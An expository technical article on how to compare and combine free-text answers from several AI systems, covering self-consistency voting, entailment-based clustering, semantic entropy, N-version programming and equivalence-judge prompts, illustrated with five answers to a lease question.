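# Comparing and combining free-text answers from several AI systems

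## Why free-text answers cannot simply be counted

Asking several AI systems (models or agents) the same question and comparing their answers can give a more reliable result than relying on any one of them. When the answers come from a short fixed list, they can be compared by counting, because nobody has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), for example, eleven language models each labelled 1,000 texts per dataset, and the label with the most votes became the group's label.

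Many questions people ask language models have no fixed list of possible answers. The answers are sentences or paragraphs, and two systems that agree completely will almost never use the same words. Anyone combining the answers has to decide when different wordings count as the same answer, and the result can depend heavily on that decision.

### Voting on short answers

The standard voting method for language models is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It uses one model rather than several. The model works through the same problem many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, so that the solutions vary. These repeated outputs are samples. A short program then extracts the final answer from each sample and counts. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025)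 gives the rule as

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\mathrm{Extract}(y_k) = a)$$

where *A* is the set of possible answers, *y*ₖ is the *k*-th of *N* samples, and the term inside the sum is one when the extracted answer equals *a* and zero otherwise. The reasoning has no vote. For a word problem about selling eggs, the program finds the phrase "The answer is", reads off the number 18 and ignores everything before it.

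The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning will tend to lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones will tend to lead to different answers. Wang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. The model scored 56.5% with a single solution built from the most probable word at each step, and 74.4% with a vote among 40 sampled solutions per problem. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the sample, adjusted for length, produced 74.1%, so weighting did not improve on a plain count.

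In self-consistency, the equals sign in the formula means exact match, so two answers count as the same only if their text is identical after simple clean-up. This is usually enough for mathematics. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) extracts the boxed result, or the last number in the response if there is no box, because two correct solutions share a result but not their working. An explanation or a piece of advice has no such result to extract.

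Wang and colleagues restricted the method to problems with a fixed set of answers, and suggested that it could extend to open text given a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023), Chen, Aksitov and colleagues have a model pick the most consistent response itself. They give an example in which the answer is a list of names and no two responses match. Exact match can fail even on a one-letter answer. It rejects "The answer to this question is A" when the expected text is "A", as Aguirre, Caso and colleagues point out in *A-VERT* (2025). This error is a false split, which treats two equivalent answers as different. Counting shared words can cause the opposite error, a false merge, because a sentence and its negation have nearly all their words in common.

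### Five answers about a lease

Suppose that five systems receive the question whether a tenant may end a lease early, and reply as follows.

- A: "Yes, with two months' notice."
- B: "Yes, after giving sixty days' notice."
- C: "Yes, with two months' notice, but only after the first year."
- D: "No, unless the landlord agrees."
- E: "Yes, with sixty days' notice and a fee."

Exact matching gives five answers with one vote each, while counting only the first word gives four votes for yes and one for no. Neither count is plainly right. The first misses the obvious agreement between A and B. The second leaves out that C's "yes" is no use to a tenant who moved in last spring, that E's "yes" costs money, and that D's "no" leaves room for a negotiated exit. Other rules are just as easy to defend and give different results.

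| What two answers must share | Groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | A / B / C / D / E | Five-way tie |
| The same yes or no | A, B, C, E / D | Four of five for "yes" |
| The same yes or no, and the same wording of the notice period | A, C / B, E / D | Two groups tie with two each |
| The same permission, notice and conditions, counting sixty days as two months | A, B / C / D / E | Largest group has two of five |
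| The same verdict on whether a first-year tenant may leave without the landlord's consent | A, B, E / C, D | Three of five for "yes" |

The fourth row has a plurality but no majority. A majority is more than half of the votes, while a plurality is the largest share, however small. Language model researchers often use "majority vote" for both, and *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* uses it for picking the label with the most votes. Below, the plurality answer is the answer of the largest group, whether or not that group holds more than half of the votes.

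In the last row, C moves to the same group as D because the question is narrower, even though C's text has not changed. Semantic equivalence therefore means that two answers have the same meaning as replies to a given question, whatever their wording.

### Four decisions

Answers are easy to group by exact match, because if one text is identical to a second, and the second to a third, then all three are identical. Any member can represent its group, because the members do not differ. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) states that majority voting assumes equivalent outputs take the same form. Free text breaks that assumption because equivalent answers can be worded differently. A method for combining free-text answers therefore has to decide what counts as the same, how to group the answers, what to return, and what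 to do if no answer wins.

The comparator is the procedure that decides whether two answers count as the same. It may use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, produced by a model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. The comparator then treats two answers as the same if the distance between their embeddings is within a set threshold. Ontalvilla and colleagues grouped samples in this way and returned the one nearest the centre of the largest group. This beat picking a sample at random by up to 17 points in mathematics and up to 4 in writing code, but by only about one point on a word-overlap score for summaries.

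Other comparators test for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "the lease ends on 31 May" entails "the lease ends in May", but not vice versa. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other.

An equivalence judge is a language model that reads two answers and reports whether they are equivalent. *D-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, extends this to comparing three answers at once. Its prompt includes the examples that "Jan 2023" matches "January 2023" and that "Paris" does not match "London". A judge can take into account a condition such as C's first-year rule, though it can also misread it.

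Much of the work on comparators comes from testing, where an evaluator compares an answer with a reference answer known to be right, so a match means the answer is correct. Aguirre and colleagues could avoid choosing a threshold by checking whether an answer was closer to the right reference or to a set of known wrong ones. For the lease question, we have no known right or wrong answers. We can only compare the five answers with one another, which takes ten comparisons instead of five, and a match between two of them shows only that they agree.

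Grouping answers into clusters is a separate decision from comparing pairs, because two answers that each match a third may not match each other. Suppose a comparator matches A with B, which mean nearly the same, and B with E, which share most of their words, but does not match A with E because of the fee. The grouping rule in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) takes the first ungrouped answer as a seed and adds every remaining answer similar enough to it. If A comes first, B joins its cluster and E does not. If B comes first, both A and E join, and the cluster holds three of the five answers. Ahmed and Elafifi instead merge the closest answers first and then compare clusters by their average distance, which makes the order of the answers matter much less.

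The method must then return an answer to the person who asked. Ahmed and Elafifi return the medoid of the largest cluster, which is the member with the highest total similarity to the others. The choice of member matters unless the answers are identical. In the lease example, if the four "yes" answers form the largest cluster, returning A omits both the fee and the first-year rule, while returning C adds a waiting period that the other three systems never mentioned.

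Sometimes the answers agree too little to justify choosing any cluster. A system can then abstain, either by returning no answer or by passing the case to a person. The *D-Mem* prompt requires two of three answers to match and otherwise reports no consensus. Ahmed and Elafifi's method always returns an answer. When two clusters tie for largest, it picks the lower-numbered one, an arbitrary rule that they rarely needed.

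### The same difficulty with numbers

Software engineers faced these decisions long before language models existed. N-version programming means running several independently written programs for one specification and voting on their outputs. Chen and Avizienis proposed it as a software counterpart to redundant hardware, as Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Separate teams work from the same requirements document in the hope that their programs will fail in different ways, but Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment cast serious doubt on that assumption.

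Exact matching is too strict even for numbers. Two correct programs that use different algorithms, or round at different steps, may return 4.9998 and 5.0001. Engineers had a general remedy by the end of the 1980s. *Software Fault Tolerance*, a NASA tutorial (Torres-Pomales, 2000), describes it as inexact voting, in which the voter treats two outputs as equal if the distance between them is below a set threshold. Some voters then return a member of the largest group. Others repeatedly discard the two values farthest apart until one remains, or compute a weighted average, which may be a value that no program produced. Averaging has no obvious equivalent for free-text answers such as "No, unless the landlord agrees".

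According to Torres-Pomales, what a voter should do when there is no clear winner depends on the application. It must be able to declare an error if safety comes first, but it may always return an output, even at the risk of being wrong, if a continuous supply matters more.

In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) worked through a case in which five of eleven programs return the correct output and three return each of two wrong ones. A majority vote fails because no output has the six votes it needs. They proposed taking the output with the most votes instead, and breaking ties at random. They recommended the random choice only if a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. Legal advice often won't meet that condition, because a tenant who moves out on a wrong answer may still owe the rent.

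### Agreement and correctness

How much a vote can show depends partly on where the votes come from. Wang and colleagues called self-consistency a "self-ensemble" because all its votes come from one model. Samples from one model share the same training and gaps in knowledge, whereas different systems may not. Ahmed and Elafifi drew up to 64 samples per question from each of three small models. Voting raised accuracy in mathematics by 10 to 29 points, but on open-ended questions it added at most 0.30 on a ten-point quality scale. When they examined one of the models more closely, they found that almost all its samples on a typical open-ended question fell into a single cluster, so there were few distinct answers to vote on. Sixty-four matching samples on the lease question would show that one model answers consistently, but they would be rather weak evidence about the law.

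Votes from separate systems can mislead too. McAllister and colleagues objected that earlier reliability models had equated agreement with correctness. When a question has only two possible outputs, as when the lease answers are reduced to yes or no, all the wrong programs agree with one another. McAllister and colleagues derived a condition for when agreement helps. If the programs fail independently, each is right with probability *p*, and there are *r* possible outputs, with the wrong ones equally likely, then wider agreement makes the answer more likely to be correct only if *p* is greater than 1/*r*. For example, if three independent systems are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question and all three agree, the chance that they are right is 0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.6³), or about 23%, compared with 40% for each system alone.

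Real systems may also make correlated errors, meaning they err together more often than they would if they failed independently, and the formula leaves this out. Voting among samples from a single model has a related weakness, even when the answers are trivial to compare. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, where each vote is a letter. Majority voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for one family of small models and on 65.7% for another. These models were weak and the questions very hard, so stronger models may well do better. But on any question where a model's most probable answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

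## When two answers say the same thing

The five counts of the lease answers differed because each used its own standard of sameness. Most researchers who compare free-text answers start from mutual entailment, which treats two answers as semantically equivalent if, given the question, each entails the other. The idea has a long history in linguistics, and *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) applied it to language models' answers.

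The test has to include the question, because only an assertion can entail anything and some answers assert nothing on their own. "Yes, with two months' notice" is one of these, but as a reply to the lease question it asserts that a tenant may end the lease early by giving two months' notice.

Mutual entailment also makes it possible to count answers again. It is an equivalence relation, because every answer entails itself, the order of the two answers makes no difference, and two answers that both match a third must match each other. It therefore sorts any set of answers into classes, one for each meaning, with each answer in exactly one class. A vote can then count the answers in each class instead of counting identical strings. Entailment as logicians define it has these properties, but the verdicts of an actual comparator do not always satisfy them.

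### Relations that resemble equivalence

Answers on the same topic can contradict each other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) paired correct answers with rewritten versions that changed only the key fact, such as replacing Paris with Madrid. A general-purpose embedding model gave 1,000 such pairs a mean similarity of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. The two texts share a subject and nearly all their words, and the embedding mostly reflects that.

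A paraphrase test that leaves out the question tends to make the opposite error, treating matching answers as different. "Paris" is not a paraphrase of "The capital of France is Paris", because a name alone isn't a claim. Kuhn and colleagues use this pair to show why context matters. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" entails the full sentence.

Two answers can also be compatible without being equivalent. In the lease example, according to C, the tenant can leave only after the first year, and according to E, the tenant must pay a fee. A lease could contain both rules, so the answers are compatible, but you can't infer the fee from C or the waiting period from E.

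Two answers can both be correct without being equivalent. For example, "Lyon" and "Nice" both correctly answer a question that asks for a city in France. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, assembled 131 questions like this, some with hundreds of acceptable answers and one with 722. Several systems could each give a different answer to such a question and all be correct.

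### Hard cases

A doesn't say when the tenant may leave, so how it relates to C depends on how the reader interprets it. If A means that the tenant may leave at any time, C contradicts it, because C rules out the first year. If A leaves the timing open, C entails A but A does not entail C. Mutual entailment fails on both readings, so A and C are different answers by the definition, even though they mean the same for a tenant in the third year of a lease.

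E and B both require sixty days' notice, but only E mentions a fee. If B leaves open whether there is a fee, E entails B, but B doesn't entail E. The instructions in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) tell annotators to look for the same core meaning "regardless of additional details", so annotators following them would accept E if B were the reference answer. That rule is sensible for marking an answer against a reference, where the marker wants to know whether the expected content is there. When comparing two answers of unknown quality, it would hide the fact that only E mentions a fee.

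Near-equal quantities also fail the strict test. Two consecutive calendar months last between 59 and 62 days. If answer A gives a notice period of two months and answer B gives 60 days, a tenant who gives notice on 1 July is free on 1 September under A and on 30 August under B. Someone deciding roughly when to move can ignore the two-day difference, but a court deciding whether a notice was valid has to take it into account.

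Researchers who write prompts for equivalence judges treat hedges differently from the way ordinary readers do. The prompt in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) counts "I think it's Jupiter" as equivalent to "Jupiter", which few people would dispute. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) goes much further, with a prompt that gives "I doubt she married Bill Clinton" and "Bill Clinton" as an example of equivalent answers to the question of whom Hillary Clinton married. In ordinary English the first is close to a denial. Ignoring the hedge makes sense when checking whether the content of the answers has changed, but a tenant deciding whether to sign for a new flat needs to know if a "yes" was firm.

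When two answers differ only in level of detail, the more specific one entails the other, but not the reverse. If the question is where the Louvre is, "Paris" entails "France", given that Paris is in France. The two answers are interchangeable for a traveller checking which country's visa rules apply, but not for a taxi driver. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* treats "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as different answers to where Barack Obama was born for the same reason.

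*C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026), a test for models that handle video, audio, images and text, defines equivalence without using entailment. A predicted answer is equivalent to the reference if a judge can identify the same entity or concept from it in context. This works well for names. It would accept "the capital of France" for "Paris", as the prompt in *Calibration Is Not Enough* also does. But if the question was what the capital of France is, that answer only repeats the question. The definition also helps little with answers such as C and E, which refer to the same thing but differ in their conditions.

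Finally, two answers can reach the same verdict for contradictory reasons. Asked whether a tenant may leave, one system might answer "Yes, because the fixed term has already ended" and another "Yes, because the fixed term has not started yet". Both count as votes for yes, but their reasons cannot both be true, and a lawyer who had to defend the verdict would want to know that.

In each of these cases, whether the two answers count as the same depends on what somebody will do with them. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) treats the equivalence relation as something to define according to the user's needs. Equivalence need not be arbitrary as a result, because the question can state the use, as the version of the lease question for first-year tenants does. Each answer then implies a reply to this narrower question, and two answers count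 as the same if their implied replies entail each other. The person who sets up the comparison has to write the narrower question, because the answers do not contain it.

A comparator can report more than one grouping when the use is unknown. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses several adapted versions of a model to estimate the probability that two answers are the same. An answer joins an existing group only if the lowest estimate is at least one half. A second, coarser grouping links groups whenever the highest estimate reaches one half. If both groupings lead to the same decision, the borderline cases do not affect it.

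### Clustering by two-way entailment

Kuhn and colleagues turned the definition into a procedure for grouping samples from one model:

1. Draw several answers to the question, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of each existing cluster. For each comparison, attach the question to both answers and have a classifier label the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, once in each direction.
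4. If both labels are entailment, add the answer to that cluster. If no cluster matches, start a new one.
5. Repeat until every answer has a cluster.

The classifier was DeBERTa-large, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, further trained on human-written pairs of sentences. Equivalence is transitive in theory, so each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each cluster. If the classifier treats sixty days as two months and otherwise applies the definition strictly, the five lease answers need seven comparisons instead of ten and form the clusters {A, B}, {C}, {D} and {E}. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged that the classifier's errors could make the clusters depend on the order of the answers, but they noticed no problem when they inspected the output.

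They also checked the comparator by hand on 300 labelled cases from each of two question sets. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about 95% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. Most of the answers were short. When they raised the randomness of the sampling far enough to produce nonsensical answers, accuracy on 100 cases fell to 61%.

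In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues kept the procedure but, for most of their experiments, replaced the classifier with GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model. They gave the model the question and both answers, and asked whether one answer entails the other.

For one experiment, on claims from biographies, they went back to DeBERTa and loosened the rule, counting two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. In the lease example, if A doesn't mention timing or fees, then C and E each entail A, and neither contradicts it. With A as the first member, the clusters become {A, B, C, E} and {D}. The result is a four-to-one "yes" that leaves out the tenant's waiting period and fee.

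### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues did not build the clusters to choose an answer. They wanted to measure how uncertain a model is about its answer, without counting its uncertainty about wording. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes. Semantic entropy applies it to clusters:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Here *c* runs over the clusters and *p*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster *c*. In the original version, *p*(*c*) is the sum of the probabilities the model gave to the texts in the cluster. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three outcomes, these answers have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

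Many commercial models do not reveal the probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proposed a discrete version in which *p*(*c*) is simply the share of the answers in the cluster. This version also works for answers from different systems, whose probabilities might not be comparable anyway. For the strict lease clusters {A, B}, {C}, {D} and {E}, the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so

$$\mathrm{SE} = -(0.4\ln 0.4 + 3 \times 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.33$$

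The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. For {A, B, C, E} and {D}, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the result is about 0.50. The other ways of grouping the lease answers give other values again:

| What two answers must share | Clusters | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | A / B / C / D / E | 1.61 |
| The same permission, notice and conditions | A, B / C / D / E | 1.33 |
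| The same yes or no, and the same wording of the notice period | A, C / B, E / D | 1.05 |
| The same verdict for a first-year tenant | A, B, E / C, D | 0.67 |
| The same yes or no | A, B, C, E / D | 0.50 |

Every row uses the same five texts. A rule that sends a case to a person when entropy exceeds 1 nat would do so in the first three rows but not in the last two. Any such cut-off can therefore be interpreted only if we know the standard used to judge whether answers are equivalent.

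Kuhn and colleagues originally tested whether high semantic entropy predicted wrong answers, using four models from Meta's OPT family, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. With the largest model, semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Entropy over the raw texts, corrected for length, scored 0.80 and 0.75, so the gain from clustering was modest. With ten samples per question, the answers formed an average of 3.89 clusters on TriviaQA questions the model got wrong, compared with 1.89 on questions it got right.

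Farquhar and colleagues found a wider gap with full-sentence answers. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets, again with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clustering and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. Clustering plausibly helps more with longer answers because there are more ways to reword a sentence than a name without changing the meaning.

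Farquhar and colleagues also described a failure caused by the standard of equivalence. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model gave "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. Two-way entailment treated the year and the full date as different answers, so the method flagged the answer as unreliable even though all the samples were consistent with the reference answer. They judged that the distinction was probably irrelevant in that context.

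### Later tests of the method

The models in those experiments are now far behind the best available, and work from 2025 and 2026 has questioned several parts of the method. McCabe and colleagues showed that ten samples are often too few. They can miss meanings that the model produces only occasionally, so the discrete version makes the model look more certain than it is. Across five small models and four question sets, uncertainty estimates from ten samples were on average lower than those from a more detailed calculation using 100.

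Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. One of their estimators, which McCabe and colleagues adapted, uses the number of meanings that appear exactly once:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}$$

where *n* is the number of answers, *k* the number of clusters and *f*₁ the number of clusters with a single member. The strict lease grouping has five answers, four clusters and three single-member clusters, so the estimate is 4 × 5 / (5 − 3) = 10 meanings. The yes-or-no grouping gives 2 × 5 / (5 − 1) = 2.5. Five answers from five different systems are not random samples from one source, so neither figure deserves much trust. They do show how strongly the strict standard implies that there are further answers nobody has seen yet.

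Hoche and colleagues divide every method of this kind into a comparison of pairs and a summary of the results. They argue that the comparison is the main weakness, but that researchers have spent their effort on the summary. Mistakes in the comparison distort the entropy. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) explains that merging distinct meanings makes it too low and splitting paraphrases makes it too high. Entailment classifiers did badly when Hoche and colleagues gave them two correct answers, one much longer than the other. For pairs like "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital, the mean similarity score was only 0.29. This seems to conflict with the accuracy of over 92% that Kuhn and colleagues measured, but the difference probably comes from the choice of pairs, since Hoche and colleagues picked theirs to expose this failure. Still, a group of systems that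 tend to give answers of different lengths would produce many such pairs, more than repeated samples from one model would.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that standard entailment classifiers often miss that a number in words equals the same number in digits, and often match dates that are merely close. To fix this, the paper converts numbers to digits before clustering and checks dates separately. Converting to digits would not settle whether "two months" and "sixty days" match, because the units differ.

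Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement comparator that reads each answer together with the question. They sampled many answers per question from one model and had another model mark each as right or wrong. They treated two right answers as a match, and a right and a wrong answer as a mismatch. Using the new comparator in existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 settings, and the best variant reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. Farquhar and colleagues had reported that the choice of comparator made little difference. Hoche and colleagues reply that none of the available comparators suited the task, and their results support this. However, their training data rely on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for questions such as "Name a city in France".

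A better comparator cannot help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because all its samples fall into one cluster and the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only confabulations, which they defined as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another run might produce a different one. Farquhar repeated the warning that the method would miss consistent mistakes in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the paper.

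The share of errors that escape detection varies widely. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), it was 39% for a set of ambiguous questions and 99% for summaries of financial documents. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied the same method to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and got an AUROC of only 0.58. That is close to the worst case, because models learn popular mistakes from their training text and repeat them with confidence. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 on its own benchmark, against 0.82 for a detector that combines semantic entropy with 30 other features. This comparison comes from the rival detector's developers, but it fits the other results.

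One response is to pool answers from several systems, since those with different training may not repeat the same mistake. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) divided about 40 samples per question among the members of a team and computed one entropy over all the clusters of matching answers. Of 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, 92% had a higher AUROC than their best member working alone with the same number of samples, but the mean improvement was under 2%. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions and mathematics, where a program could decide which answers matched, so the results don't include the errors that a comparator would add on free text.

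### Equivalence that a program can check

Mathematics, computer code and other formal answers allow a stricter comparison, because a program can check whether two of them are equivalent. Till and colleagues treated two solutions as the same if their final answers were mathematically equal, whatever the reasoning. Exact matching would count "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, as it would (*x* + 1)² and *x*² + 2*x* + 1. A symbolic checker can subtract one expression from the other and simplify. If the result is zero, the two are equal.

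Failure to reach zero proves much less, because the checker may lack the right rule for simplifying the expression. It can also go wrong when the question leaves assumptions unstated. For example, the square root of *x*² equals *x* if *x* is a length, but not if *x* may be negative. The checker can also make mistakes with units if it strips them off and compares only the numbers. And since it checks only the final result, it can't distinguish a sound derivation from a flawed one that happens to reach the right answer. That matters a great deal to a teacher marking the work, though hardly at all to someone who just needs the number.

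Programs are harder to compare as text, because two programs that do the same job may have no line in common. The usual solution is to run them on the same inputs and group those that return the same outputs. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, generated many candidate programs for each problem and clustered the promising ones this way. It then submitted one program from each of the largest clusters. Execution-based voting uses the same comparison to choose a single program, typically one whose outputs match those of the most other programs.

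Running two programs can show that they differ, but it can't prove that they always agree. For example, one leap-year program might check only whether the year is divisible by four, while another also handles the exceptions for century years. They agree on every year from 1901 to 2099 but differ on 2100, so a test that draws its inputs from recent history would put them in one cluster. Comparing outputs can also split correct programs into different clusters. If the task accepts any shortest route between two towns, two correct programs can return different routes. Correct programs can also differ on inputs that the task rules out, because the task doesn't specify what a program should do with them.

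A formal proof of equivalence covers every permitted input. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that uses a language model to write variants of an existing function and keeps only those it can prove equivalent to the original. The variants are intended for N-version programming, to protect against faults in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. A compiler error that corrupts one variant may leave a differently written one intact.

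Each variant must compile on its own, compile as part of the larger project, pass the project's existing tests, and pass a formal equivalence check. The equivalence checker analyses the compiler's intermediate code rather than running the program on examples. This check comes last because it takes the most computation. Starting from 30 C functions in six open-source projects, Ron and colleagues obtained 234 variants that passed all four checks. Some variants were in Go rather than C, which was possible because the checker compares intermediate code, not source text.

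The tool also discards a variant if the checker cannot complete a proof within a set limit of time and memory. Ron and colleagues describe failure at this step as direct evidence that the programs differ, but running out of time means only that the checker found no proof. This may produce a false split, which is harmless here because the tool can generate another variant. In a vote among independently written programs, a false split would take a vote away from a correct answer.

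The checker may have a bug and accept a variant that is not equivalent. *Galápagos* guards against this by running the surviving variants together and stopping the program if their outputs differ. Even a sound proof covers only what the functions compute, so a variant that takes a hundred times as long can count as equivalent. The proof also assumes that the original function is correct. If that function wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year, every variant that passes the proof will do the same.

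## Models that judge whether answers are equivalent

Comparing the lease answers requires reading them, because ordinary language lacks the exact rules that let a checker prove two programs equivalent. People are too slow to read every pair, so a model called an equivalence judge does it instead. The person who writes the judge's prompt decides what information it receives, what standard it applies and what form its verdict takes.

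### What the prompt contains

*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions about very large document collections, used DeepSeek-V3 to judge one pair of answers at a time. The judge receives the problem and two texts headed "Answer 1" and "Answer 2". It must decide whether they have the same value or meaning, whatever their notation, "without attempting to solve the original problem". It writes an explanation and then YES or NO in double square brackets, so that a program can find the verdict. Answer 2 is always the reference answer, but nothing in the prompt reveals this, so the same prompt would work for two answers of unknown quality, such as A and B in the lease example.

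The two-of-three prompt in *D-Mem* has a stricter counterpart, in which the judge sees the question and three answers and reports a consensus only if all three match. Its instructions cover cases that the *CorpusQA* prompt leaves to the judge's discretion. Lists match in any order unless the question asks for a ranking, but a list of two items does not match a list of three. "Paris" does not match "Paris, Texas" if the question needs the specific place. When all three answers match, the judge picks one and copies it word for word. It prefers answers without phrases such as "It is" or "I think", then answers in a standard format, and then the shortest. It returns the verdict and the chosen answer in a short structured record.

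A single call replaces three comparisons here, and because the judge gives only one verdict, it cannot contradict itself across pairs. However, a report of no consensus could mean that one answer differed or that all three did. Because the same call also chooses the answer, a wrong match can lead to a wrong choice. If the judge wrongly matched lease answers A and C, the preference for short answers would favour A, and the tenant would not be told about the first-year rule.

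The strict prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's word-overlap score on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, from 51.2 to 53.5 out of 100. The two-of-three prompt reached only 51.3. But the strict version used about 15,800 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question, compared with 2,200 for a single answer. Much of the gain probably came from rereading the whole conversation, which the system does after a disagreement. Rereading it for every question scored 55.3.

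Other prompts spend most of their words on the standard of equivalence. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, test whether AI customer-service agents resist manipulation, and use GPT-4.1 to compare the free-text descriptions that agents enter in customer records. Two descriptions match if one rephrases the other or elaborates a detail already in it. They do not match if either adds a separate fact that would change what the record contains or what the agent does. The prompt illustrates the rule with these pairs:

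| Description A | Description B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Damage on the sofa | Damage on the sofa and its foot | Equivalent |
| Damage on the sofa | Damage on the sofa and the carpet | Different |
| Lost access to the device for login codes | Phone stolen, so no login codes | Equivalent |
| Tear on the right armrest | Tear on the left armrest | Different |

By this rule, E's fee and C's first-year condition are separate facts, so neither answer matches A. *D-Mem* grades final answers with a far more lenient prompt, which tells the judge to be "generous" and accept any answer that touches on the same topic as the reference. Taken literally, this instruction would match A with D, although one answer is that the tenant may leave and the other is that the tenant may not.

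Some evaluators use a judge only when simpler methods fail. Mukherjee and colleagues clean up the answers, test for an exact match, and call the judge only if that test fails. This saves money and prevents the judge from marking identical answers as different. Hashemi Rad and colleagues require exact equality for structured fields, such as where a refund goes, and leave only the descriptions to the judge. The lease answers could be compared the same way if each system gave its yes or no in a separate field.

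### From trained classifiers to general-purpose judges

Before general-purpose models were good enough to judge whether answers are equivalent, researchers trained classifiers to do it. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected over 23,000 human ratings of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Raters compared a candidate answer with a reference answer and said whether the candidate would give the person asking at least the same information, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. Bulian and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the ratings.

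The classifier agreed with the human verdict on 89.66% of test pairs. Counting shared words, with a tuned cut-off, agreed on 82.93%. Exact match agreed on 54.69%, but no test pair matched exactly, so it rejected every pair and its score is the share that people also rejected. Two people rating the same pair gave the same verdict 92% of the time.

Bulian and colleagues also varied the classifier's input. On one set of answers, its accuracy was 89.27% with the two answers alone and 90.70% with the question added. The question helps with pairs such as "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers", which mean the same only if the question asks about teachers. Then adding the source passage lowered accuracy to 89.53%, perhaps because most of the passage was irrelevant.

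Their definition of equivalence is asymmetric. A candidate can improve on the reference by adding relevant detail and still count as equivalent, but omitting relevant detail that the reference contains would count against it. A symmetrized version of the classifier scored only 84.56% on the same ratings. In a vote, such a judge might accept C in place of A but not A in place of C, and the person running the vote would still have to decide whether to group the two answers.

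Language models no longer need special training to judge whether answers are equivalent. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using a model to mark free-text answers. In one, the judge sees the question and the answer and must work out whether the answer is right. In the other, called answer matching, the judge also sees a reference answer and only has to decide whether the two answers match.

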